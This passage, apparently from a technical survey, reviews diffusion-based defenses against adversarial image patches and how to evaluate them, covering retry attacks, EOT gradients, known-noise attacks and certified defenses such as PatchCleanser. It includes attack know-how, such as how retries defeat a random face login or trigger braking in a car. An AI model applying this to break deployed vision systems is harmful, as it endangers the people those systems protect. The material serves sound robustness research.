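1 − (1 − p)^n

A defender can instead run the defense n times on each image and take a majority vote. For an odd n, the patch then succeeds with probability

Σ_(k > n/2) C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k)

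where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. This assumes that all the wrong runs give the same label. If they disagree, the true label can win with fewer than half the votes.

| Success on one run | At least one success in 10 tries | Success against a majority vote of 11 | At least one success in 10 tries against the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 30% | 97% | 8% | 56% |
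| 60% | 99.99% | 75% | almost 100% |

Voting across runs helps the defender against a patch that usually fails, but it makes a patch that usually works even more reliable. It is also slow, since eleven runs at DiffPAD's published speed would take 27 seconds per image.

The relevant column depends on how the system uses its images. If the system acts on a single picture, the single-run rate applies. A face login that allows retries is much easier to beat, because an attacker whose patch works 30% of the time can keep trying until it succeeds. Even if the account locks after three failures, the attacker has a 66% chance of getting in.

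For video, the protection depends on what the attacker needs. If one false detection is enough to make a car brake, every frame is another try, and at 30 frames per second the attacker gets ten tries in a third of a second. If the patch has to hide a person in all ten frames, a 30% success rate per frame gives a 0.0006% chance of success. A system that combines several frames before acting is closer to the majority vote. These figures are rough, since p changes as the camera moves and a patch that works well from one angle may work on every frame taken from that angle.

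### What happens when the attacker can retry

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call the advantage of retrying the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until their parents give in. If a random defense classifies an input correctly with probability c, it gets N tries in a row right with probability c^N. A defense with fixed noise gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting the same input gains the attacker nothing. On average, the two defenses are equally accurate on the first try, but only the random one gets worse after that. This doesn't hold for every image, because the fixed noise may be a bad draw for some.

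Lucas and colleagues showed the effect on randomized smoothing, a defense that classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the results into votes of different sizes. With enough retries, the random version became less accurate than the fixed one at every vote size, including the original defense's 100 copies per vote.

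*DiffHammer*, the attack by Wang and colleagues, builds retries into the score. It counts an image as robust only if the defense classifies it correctly in all of several runs. In tests on three diffusion purifiers, between 32.6% and 46.3% of attacked images fooled the defense in some of ten runs but not in others. A single run can't distinguish an image that fails 10% of the time from one that fails 90% of the time. For DiffPure, the single-run estimate was 59.6% and the ten-run score was 41.7%. (The paper prints the two labels the other way round, but its text calls the single-run figure an overestimate.)

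Wang and colleagues also prove that, to get an unbiased estimate of the risk from retries, an evaluator needs at least as many runs as the attacker has tries. With fewer runs, the usual estimate tends to be too optimistic.

Some of these failures would happen without an attack. On clean images, DiffPure was right in 90.98% of individual runs, but only 76.56% of the images had no errors across repeated runs. The errors were concentrated on certain images. If every image had had the same error rate, only 39% would have gone ten runs without an error. A score based on retries is therefore a poor measure of an attack unless it is reported with the same score for clean images.

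*Stochastic Security* (2020), which presents a purifier based on a different kind of generative model, takes the opposite view of how to score a random defense. It defines the defended classifier as an average over all the noise:

F(x) = E[ f(T(x)) ]

Here T is the random purifier and f is the classifier behind it. F is not random, and an attack succeeds only if F gives the wrong label. The paper argues that an evaluator must therefore average enough runs before declaring success, since one wrong answer may be an unlucky draw. This is the right score for a system that averages many runs. It would hide a serious weakness in a system that runs the defense once per image, because a patch that fools that system 30% of the time would usually count as a failure.

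### Does the noise keep attackers from finding a patch?

Noisy gradients are often a smaller obstacle than they seem. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) attacked five random defenses that earlier researchers had broken with EOT, which averages gradients over several runs. They used only one run per step, and in some cases smaller or more numerous steps. Their attacks succeeded 96.1% to 100% of the time, compared with 100% for the original attacks. Against a defense that randomly rescales each image, 200 gradients were enough, while the earlier attack had computed 30,000.

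Their explanation is that PGD already averages over the noise, because each step uses a different random run and the random errors partly cancel over many small steps. EOT became useful when the defense added more noise. Against randomized smoothing with a noise level of 0.5, a targeted attack with 1,000 gradient computations succeeded 34.8% of the time with 1,000 steps of one run each, and 40.3% of the time with 100 steps of ten runs each.

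The number of runs an attacker needs varies between defenses. *ADBM* reports that increasing the number of runs or steps further did not strengthen its attack on DiffPure. *DRIFT* (2025) tested a different random defense with a perturbation limit of 8/255, and found that accuracy fell by about 19 percentage points as the number of runs per step rose from 5 to 20. Of that drop, 6.34 points came between 10 and 20 runs, so the attack was still getting stronger when the test ended.

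Gao and colleagues also identify a limit that applies even when a defense uses plenty of randomness. A classifier is invariant to the noise if it gives an image the same label whatever noise the defense draws. A useful defense needs a lot of invariance, or it would misclassify clean images. But if the classifier is completely invariant, the noise has no effect on its labels and can't protect it.

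A simple example is a classifier that has to tell two classes apart from a single number x. In each class, x follows a bell curve with a variance of 1, centered on −1 for one class and +1 for the other. The best undefended classifier checks whether x is above zero. The defense adds a random number with a mean of 1 and variance σ² to x, which shifts the inputs and spreads them out.

The table applies their formulas with σ = 1 and an attacker who can move x by up to 0.5. Retraining moves the classifier's threshold to account for the shift, and voting then averages away the noise.

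| Classifier | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Share of initially correct inputs that stay correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random defense | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Random defense, retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Random defense, retrained, with voting | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, where the random defense looks best before retraining. Its advantage shrinks and then disappears as retraining and voting restore accuracy. The middle column is even less favorable to the defense because, in these numbers, adding noise never increases the share of all inputs that the classifier gets right under attack. The defense seems more robust because it already misclassifies some of the inputs that an attacker would otherwise have changed.

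Experiments on photographs showed the same trade-off. Gao and colleagues tested BaRT, a defense that applies several random transformations in sequence, on ten ImageNet classes. Fine-tuning the classifier on transformed images raised its clean accuracy above 90%, but also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. Randomized smoothing also lost robustness, but not as much.

A diffusion defense adds noise, as the toy example does, but it also removes part of the attacker's change, and voting doesn't undo that removal. The trade-off applies only to the protection that comes from randomness. In DIFFender, for instance, the repainted area varies from run to run, but a good classifier should recognize a dog whatever the grass beside it looks like. If it does, the randomness of the repainting has little influence on the label, whether or not the image had a patch.

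*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* reports a related trade-off for DiffPure. Adding an extra random correction during denoising made the defense more robust to adaptive attacks but slightly reduced its accuracy on clean images.

Randomness does help against attackers who know little about the defense and can submit only a few images, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. It also has a clear purpose in randomized smoothing, where it makes a mathematical guarantee possible. Tramèr and colleagues concluded from one of the defenses they broke that randomness rarely helps unless there is a principled reason for including it.

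### When different runs have different weaknesses

Averaging gradients works well if one patch can fool most runs of the defense. But suppose half the runs are vulnerable to patch A and the other half to a very different patch B. Patch A might fool 90% of the first half and none of the second, or 45% of runs overall. An attacker who averages the gradients from both halves could end up with a compromise between A and B that might fool only 20% of all runs.

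Wang and colleagues call this the gradient dilemma. They prove that it occurs under certain assumptions about the shape of the loss, if the best attacks on the two groups of runs are far enough apart. DiffHammer tries to avoid it by concentrating on the largest group of runs that share a weakness. At each step, it:

1. runs the defense several times and computes the classifier's gradient with respect to each purified image;
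2. estimates from these gradients how likely each run is to belong to the group;
3. averages the gradients, giving more weight to runs that probably belong; and
4. sends the weighted average back through the denoising chain of one representative run.

The last step, called gradient grafting, saves most of the computation by requiring one backward pass through the diffusion model instead of one for every run. The result is an approximation, because the other runs would have transformed the gradient somewhat differently.

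On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 4/255, DiffHammer reduced DiffPure's average accuracy to 66.62%, compared with 69.80% for PGD with EOT. It came within 10% of the best performance after 26 steps, while PGD took 125. But the selective step had little or no advantage once Kassis and colleagues corrected the error in its code. That error doesn't weaken the case for repeated scoring, since a stronger attack would have found at least as many vulnerable images.

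### What if the attacker knows the noise?

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* separates randomness from purification by giving the attacker the exact noise the defense will use. The defense is then a fixed function, so the attacker can compute its gradient without averaging. The paper calls this the deterministic white-box setting.

It compares two versions of DiffPure on CIFAR-10. Both add random noise to the image at the start. One then denoises with the DDIM sampler, which adds no more noise, and the other uses the standard sampler, which adds new noise at every step. When the attacker knew only the initial noise, the DDIM version lost almost all its robustness, while the standard version kept much of it. The standard version collapsed only when the attacker also knew the noise added during denoising.

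The two versions behaved differently when the attacker knew the initial noise, which suggests that purification doesn't work mainly by masking the attack with that noise. The paper concludes that randomness protects the purifier by keeping attackers from finding the most effective direction for the attack.

Yuezhang and Wei (2025) confirm the drop and try to explain it in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*. They attacked purifiers first with knowledge of the noise and then without it. The ImageNet attacks used BPDA, which leaves the purifier out of the backward pass, so the reported ImageNet accuracies are probably too high.

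| Images and limit | Noise unknown, one run per step | Noise unknown, EOT | Noise known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 71.9% | 59.3% | 23.7% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 63.7% | 59.0% | 29.5% |

They treat the accuracy that remains when the attacker knows the noise as the purifier's real robustness. It comes from what they call compression. When they purified slightly different versions of an image with the same noise, the versions' typical distance from the center of the group shrank from 1.00 before purification to 0.24 after, so about three quarters of the attacker's change disappeared. More denoising steps gave more compression and higher accuracy. When the attacker knew the noise, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.1% with 10 noise steps, 23.7% with 100 and 35.3% with 150.

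With different noise on each run, the distance grew to 3.28 instead. Purification also moved attacked images farther from the clean originals, from an average distance of 1.08 to 3.64. The purifier removes most of the attacker's change but adds a larger random one, which usually doesn't cause a misclassification, so it does not simply restore the clean image.

Yuezhang and Wei attribute the rest of the measured robustness, 48 points on CIFAR-10, to gradient masking. That conclusion goes too far, because an attacker who knows the noise has a real advantage that better gradients can't replace. Let a(δ, ξ) be 1 if the defense is correct when the attacker makes the change δ and the defense draws the noise ξ, and 0 if it is wrong. Then

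E_ξ[ min_δ a(δ, ξ) ] ≤ min_δ E_ξ[ a(δ, ξ) ]

On the left, the attacker sees the noise first and tailors the change to it. On the right, the attacker must choose one change before the defense draws the noise. Suppose there are three equally likely draws, each vulnerable to a different change. An attacker who knows the draw always wins, but one who doesn't can win only a third of the time, even with perfect gradients and unlimited computing power.

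Yuezhang and Wei's evidence for masking also fits this explanation. They found that attacks made for different draws pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.08, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. EOT's direction had a similarity of 0.17 to the best attack for the draw used in the test. They consider this far from optimal. But if every pair of directions has a similarity of 0.08, even the average of infinitely many has a similarity of only √0.08, or about 0.28, to the direction for a new draw. We should therefore expect a low similarity from an attacker who can't see the noise, however good the gradients are.

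A later attack suggests that about 36 of the 48 points came from weak attacks. Du and colleagues used exact gradients, without knowing the noise, and reduced a version of DiffPure with discrete steps to 35.48%. The remaining 12 points may reflect protection from noise that the attacker can't predict, or weaknesses that attackers haven't yet found. This split is only approximate because the two teams used different test images and evaluation procedures.

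An attacker can sometimes realistically know the noise. Computers generate noise from a starting number called a seed, and an attacker who learns the seed can reproduce every draw. If the defense's public code sets the same seed for every image, the accuracy with known noise is the defense's robust accuracy. If the seed is secret and unpredictable, that accuracy is a worst case that the attacker can't normally reach.

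### Using the same noise every time

Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness where possible, so that an attacker would gain nothing by resubmitting the same image. They tested three defenses with fixed noise. Randomized smoothing and a purifier using an energy-based model were about as robust as before. The third, DiffPure, had 88% robust accuracy with new noise on every run, 83% when it alternated between two noise patterns, and 67% when it always used the same one. With three patterns, it did as well as with new noise on every run. They conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from denoising rather than randomness.

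This seems to contradict the 23.7% that Yuezhang and Wei measured, probably because the DiffPure test by Lucas and colleagues was much weaker. Their 88% is close to DiffPure's accuracy on clean images, so the attack caused few errors. They also describe the initial noise as DiffPure's only random component, although its standard sampler draws more noise during denoising. If they fixed only the initial noise, the defense was still partly random, and *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* found that partial randomness was enough to preserve much of its measured robustness. The jump from 67% to 83% with a second noise pattern also suggests a weak attack, because an attacker who knows both patterns can compute the gradient for each and average the two exactly.

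Fixed noise has a more certain benefit for evaluators, who can check by brute force whether an attack is missing errors because of poor gradients. Lucas and colleagues choose a few random directions in which to change an image, test a grid of points along them, and compare the results with PGD restricted to the same directions. If the grid search finds errors that PGD misses, the defense is probably obscuring the gradients and making gradient attacks unreliable.

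They tried this on k-Winners-Take-All, a defense without randomness that other researchers had already broken. The grid found 95% of the images that any of their methods could attack, while a single run of PGD found 63%. On an undefended classifier, the figures were 98% and 92%. Twenty restarts closed most of the gap on the defended classifier, raising PGD to 91%.

For a slow diffusion defense, the method is practical only in very few dimensions. At 2.45 seconds per run, testing 1,001 points along one line would take DiffPAD about 41 minutes per image. Testing a six-dimensional grid with nine points per dimension would take about 15 days.

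## Do these findings carry over to patch defenses, and how should one be tested?

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an attack that computes gradients through the denoising steps of DIFFender, DiffPAD or a similar patch defense. The attacks that lowered DiffPure's accuracy are therefore only indirect evidence about these defenses.

The adaptive attack by Ma and colleagues comes closest to testing a single stage, with an extra loss term that targets DISPATCH's localization. Their description doesn't make clear whether the gradients passed through the diffusion model. If the attacker treated the repainted patch as a fixed image, each update ignored how changing the patch would change the repainting.

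Computing exact gradients would be feasible for DISPATCH, which uses only five denoising steps and regenerates an image in 0.28 seconds. If one gradient takes about four times as long as a forward pass, 5,000 updates on batches of eight images would take about 12 GPU-hours.

### Patches made without the defense in mind

*IAP* reports the most damaging published result, using hard-to-see patches that target an undefended ResNet-50. The table gives the share of images that ResNet-50 still labeled "toaster," the attacker's chosen label, after each defense. MPGD is PGD restricted to the patch area, with each pixel value changing by at most 16/255.

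| Attack | Success through DIFFender | Success through DiffPAD |
|---|---|---|
| AdvP | 35.5% | 33.2% |
| LaVAN | 53.2% | 39.8% |
| GDPA | 57.0% | 52.1% |
| MPGD | 95.7% | 92.1% |
| IAP | 99.8% | 98.6% |

Both defenses had a robust accuracy close to zero against IAP's patches. MPGD's patches got past them almost as often, even though they were easy for people to see. When 28 volunteers compared attacked images with clean ones, they identified the attacked image 94.5% of the time for MPGD and 4.2% for IAP.

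A rough calculation shows why DiffPAD would miss an MPGD patch. If DiffPAD restored the clean image exactly, the restored image would differ from the attacked one by at most 16 brightness levels inside the patch. The patches covered 14% of the image, so they would add at most 0.14 × 16², or about 36, to the mean squared error. DiffPAD treats any image with a mean squared error below 62 as clean. If errors elsewhere pushed the image over that cutoff, the threshold for a single pixel would be at least 0.066 × 62 + 14.90, or about 19, which a change of 16 could not reach by itself.

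When a defense that relies on localization fails to find the patch, it passes the image on with the patch intact. DiffPure would still add noise to the patch.

The patches were much larger than the 5% of the image that Kang and colleagues used in most of their tests, or the 3% to 7% that Fu and colleagues used to set DiffPAD's threshold. IAP's success rate drops with smaller patches. On an undefended Swin Transformer, it fell from 99.4% with patches covering 14% of the image to 72.2% at 2%, though it stayed above 90% for patches of 4% or more. The result against DIFFender may also depend on the implementation, because the released code was incomplete. That is less of a concern for DiffPAD, since Xiao Zhang worked on both DiffPAD and IAP.

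### Which findings carry over

The patch defenses share their main parts with DiffPure: a denoising network, a sampler and random noise. The adaptive tests of DIFFender and DiffPAD also relied on BPDA, which overstated DiffPure's accuracy by more than 30 points in tests by Kassis and colleagues. BPDA probably overstated the robustness of the patch defenses too.

The size of the drop may not carry over, because patch defenses treat the attacker's pixels differently. DiffPure keeps a noisy version of every pixel, so part of the attack always reaches the denoising network. In DIFFender and DiffPAD, a mask that covers the whole patch deletes its pixels before restoration begins. The repainted area then depends only on its surroundings, and the gradient for the patch pixels is zero as long as the mask stays the same. No choice of pixels would help the attacker under that mask, so the zero gradient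 is not a case of gradient masking. Some gradient returns if the mask leaves a strip of the patch exposed.

DISPATCH is closer to purification in this respect, because its checkerboard repainting lets the attacker's pixels influence the result even if the final mask is perfect.

The two kinds of attacker can also change an image in different ways. In a 256 by 256 color image, an ℓ∞ attacker can change all 196,608 values, but only slightly. A patch covering 5% of the image contains about 9,800 values, and the attacker can set each one to any value in its range. A high-contrast patch fools the classifier more easily but is also easier to find. IAP and MPGD still succeeded with much less contrast, at least with large patches.

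So the lesson about measurement carries over, but DiffPure's accuracy of about 42% does not predict what DIFFender or DiffPAD would score. Their robustness depends mostly on localization. Let c be the share of images on which the mask covers the patch, a_1 the accuracy on those images, and a_0 the accuracy on the rest. Robust accuracy is then

R = c · a_1 + (1 − c) · a_0

Suppose the mask covers ordinary patches on 95% of images, with a_1 = 92% and a_0 = 10%. Robust accuracy is then 87.9%. If a better attack reduces coverage to 40%, robust accuracy falls to 42.8%, and raising a_1 to 96% with better repainting would recover less than two points. The attacker can also lower a_1, but only by changing the mask, for instance by making the defense cover much more than the patch.

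Localization gradients are easier for an attacker to get from DIFFender than from DiffPAD. DIFFender runs its six localization calls in parallel, so a gradient passes through only one of them between the mask and the patch, while in DiffPAD it passes through 20 calls in a row. At the memory use quoted earlier for a 2-gigabyte diffusion model, backpropagation without checkpointing would need about 30 gigabytes for DIFFender's six calls and 94 for DiffPAD's 20.

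DIFFender's long restoration chain offers little protection here because it runs after the mask is made, so an attack on localization can skip it. DiffPAD's long computation gives it more protection, though probably not much, since attackers have already computed exact gradients through DiffPure's 100 calls.

### Checking the gradients and each stage

An evaluation should begin by checking the gradients, because a mistake there makes every later result look better for the defense. The evaluator picks a random direction v inside the patch, fixes the defense's noise, and compares the computed gradient with a finite difference:

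∇L(x) · v ≈ ( L(x + h·v) − L(x − h·v) ) / (2h)

Suppose h is 0.01 and the two losses are 2.314 and 2.306. The slope along v is then 0.4, and correct gradient code should give nearly the same number. If h is much smaller, rounding errors dominate the difference, and if it is much larger, the loss may curve between the two points. For DiffPAD, testing 20 directions on each of ten images would take about 16 minutes. That is very little time compared with a full attack, and the test could reveal coding mistakes like those that Kassis and colleagues found in attacks on DiffPure.

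A hard threshold can make the gradients on both sides of the comparison zero, in which case their agreement doesn't show that the gradient computation is correct. The evaluator should replace the threshold with a smooth function on both sides, check those gradients, and then score the finished patches on the real defense, with the hard threshold in place.

The next step is to test restoration separately by giving the defense the true patch mask, so localization cannot fail. With the noise fixed, changing the patch pixels should then have no effect on the output of DIFFender or DiffPAD. If it does, information from the patch is getting past the mask, perhaps because the encoder processes the image before the defense blanks out the patch. Otherwise, the remaining errors come from content hidden by the patch and from imperfect repainting, and they show roughly how much accuracy would be lost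 even with perfect localization.

Two papers from 2026 use similar comparisons. One of them, *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, tests a patch against models that describe infrared images in words. The attack succeeded 94.33% of the time without a defense. An image-repair method reduced this to 45.33% when it had no information about the patch's location, and to 24.67% when it did. Knowing the location therefore lowered the success rate by about 21 percentage points, but almost a quarter of the attacks still worked.

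*Detect and Suppress* (2026) presents a patch defense for models that control robots. In one test, the robot completed 30.4% of its tasks without the defense, 46.4% with it, and 50.0% when a perfect detector replaced the real one, so a better detector could have added only about four points. When the defense intervened constantly instead of waiting for a detection, the robot completed no tasks. A test of localization therefore has to count false alarms as well as missed patches.

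For localization, the evaluator should report the share of the patch left exposed and the share of the clean area masked, because intersection over union combines the two errors into one number.

A test that attacks localization alone should count only patches that escape detection and still fool the undefended classifier, because the attacker could always avoid detection by restoring the original pixels. If the attack finds no such patches, even with correct gradients and plenty of steps, that is good evidence that the localization stage is robust. If it finds some, the evaluator has to check whether they also fool the complete system.

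The main attack should target that complete system. Tramèr and colleagues recommend this where possible. They also recommend finding the part of a defense that matters most and using a loss that reliably tracks the attack's success. The combined loss in the DISPATCH test did not track success well because it left out the defended detector's final output.

### Strengthening the attack until accuracy stops falling

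Once the gradients are correct, the evaluator can increase the number of attack steps and the number of random runs per step (EOT samples). The two need separate tests, because extra steps may not help while the gradients are still very noisy. A simple rule is to keep doubling each number until a doubling lowers robust accuracy by less than the measurement error. With 512 images and an accuracy around 70%, the standard error is about two percentage points. Using the same images at every setting makes small changes easier to detect.

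Published tests often use fixed numbers instead. *NADD*, a recent purification paper, used 200 steps on CIFAR-10 but only 20 on ImageNet, with 20 random runs per step. Each step takes more compute on larger images, but there is no reason to think larger images need fewer steps. A reader can't tell whether 20 steps were enough unless the evaluator also tries 40.

Testers should then compare the adaptive attack with simpler attacks, such as a transferred patch made for the undefended model. If the transferred patch does more damage, the adaptive attack is faulty, since it could have started from that patch. The adaptive attack in the infrared study passes this check. After adversarial training, the original patch succeeded 15.33% of the time, while a patch optimized again for the retrained model succeeded 78.00% of the time. Future tests of these defenses should include IAP among the transferred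 attacks.

Attacks that don't use gradients are a second check, because a threshold or a bad gradient approximation can't misdirect them. They can be very simple. In *Detect and Suppress*, an ordinary picture of a robot gripper cut an undefended model's task success to 30.4%, compared with 46.8% under a patch attack called UADA.

The final score should count an image as robust only if it survives every attack, because separate averages can greatly overstate robustness. DIFFender scored 88.3%, 71.9%, 75.0% and 53.5% on Inception V3 under four attacks. Its accuracy against the best attack for each image could be as high as 53.5%, if the weaker attacks succeeded only on images that the strongest one also broke, or as low as zero, if the attacks succeeded on largely different images.

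Another check is to enlarge the patch. Kang and colleagues tested AdvP at five sizes on Inception V3. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

| Share of the image covered | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 64.3 | 50.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Jedi | 61.7 | 56.4 | 67.6 | 42.2 | 33.8 |
| SAC | 81.8 | 83.8 | 84.2 | 60.9 | 34.8 |
| DIFFender | 86.1 | 87.3 | 88.3 | 70.5 | 56.6 |

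All three defenses did better against 5% patches than against 0.5% patches. More space should never make a well-optimized attack weaker, even if large patches may be easier to find, because the attacker can fill most of the area with the original pixels and keep a small patch inside. DIFFender's gain was only about 11 images out of 512 and could be chance. Still, its accuracy did not fall over a range of patch sizes in which the undefended classifier's accuracy fell from 64.3% to zero, which suggests that the attack used the extra space poorly.

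If the patch covers the whole image, the attacker can replace the image with a photograph of something else, and no defense can recover the original label. Accuracy should therefore approach zero as the patch grows. If it levels off well above zero, the attack is failing. At intermediate sizes, a plain gray square in the same position shows how much accuracy the classifier loses from occlusion alone.

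### What to report

A defense that uses random noise needs two scores, one for a single run and one for several tries with the same patch. Both should also include clean images.

The report should also give the number of steps, random runs and restarts, and the total GPU-hours, because a robust accuracy of 80% after ten GPU-hours is weaker evidence of robustness than the same figure after 1,000. Competing defenses should face attacks of similar strength. Kayhan and Yan's test of audio defenses is a useful example because they attacked each defense through its own forward pass.

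The results should cover more than one patch shape. In the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, DIFFender had an average precision of 57.35 against the square T-SEA patches and 27.40 against AdvCloak's rectangular ones. The two attacks also differ in other ways, so shape may not be the only cause of the gap. Shape is especially important for DiffPAD, which always masks a square.

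Tests should also include simpler systems for comparison. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, examined defenses that adjust the input or the classifier for each new image. None significantly improved on static defenses, which make no such adjustment, and some made the underlying classifier less robust while taking more computation. For a patch defense, comparisons with the classifier alone and with the same masks filled with black would show whether diffusion-based repainting adds enough robustness to justify its running time.

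### Defenses with a guarantee

A certified defense avoids much of this work, because its guarantee comes from a proof and doesn't depend on the strength of any attack. *PatchCleanser* (2022), by Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, is a well-known example for image classifiers. It covers different parts of the image with a set of masks, without trying to locate the patch. The masks are positioned so that at least one hides any patch up to a chosen size.

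PatchCleanser first classifies the image under each mask. If all the labels agree, it returns that label. If some labels disagree with the majority, it adds a second mask to those images, trying every position in turn, and accepts a minority label only if it never changes. A wrong label can't pass this test, because one of the second masks will hide the patch and the classifier will then give the right label. If the first mask already hid the patch, the right label stays the same under every second mask.

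The proof requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, which a defender can check without running an attack. On ImageNet, 62.1% of images met this condition for a square patch covering 2% of the pixels, and accuracy on clean images was 83.9%. Accuracy under any attack within that size bound is therefore at least 62.1%, whereas testing with a particular attack gives only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy.

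A certified guarantee holds only under its assumptions, so a certificate for 2% patches does not cover the 14% patches in the IAP test. Ma and colleagues tested ObjectSeeker, a certified defense for object detectors, on images with a patch on every person, although its guarantee assumes a single patch. Under AdvPatch, Faster R-CNN scored 0.184 with ObjectSeeker and 0.510 without it. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* also reports that the computation ObjectSeeker needs grows exponentially with the number of patches.

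PatchCleanser's certificate covers about 74% of the images it classifies correctly when clean. DIFFender still classified 87% to 88% of such images correctly under AdvP patches covering 1% to 5% of the image. The comparison is only approximate because the classifiers and test images differ, but an attack that lowered DIFFender's figure by just 14 points or so would bring it below PatchCleanser's guaranteed figure.
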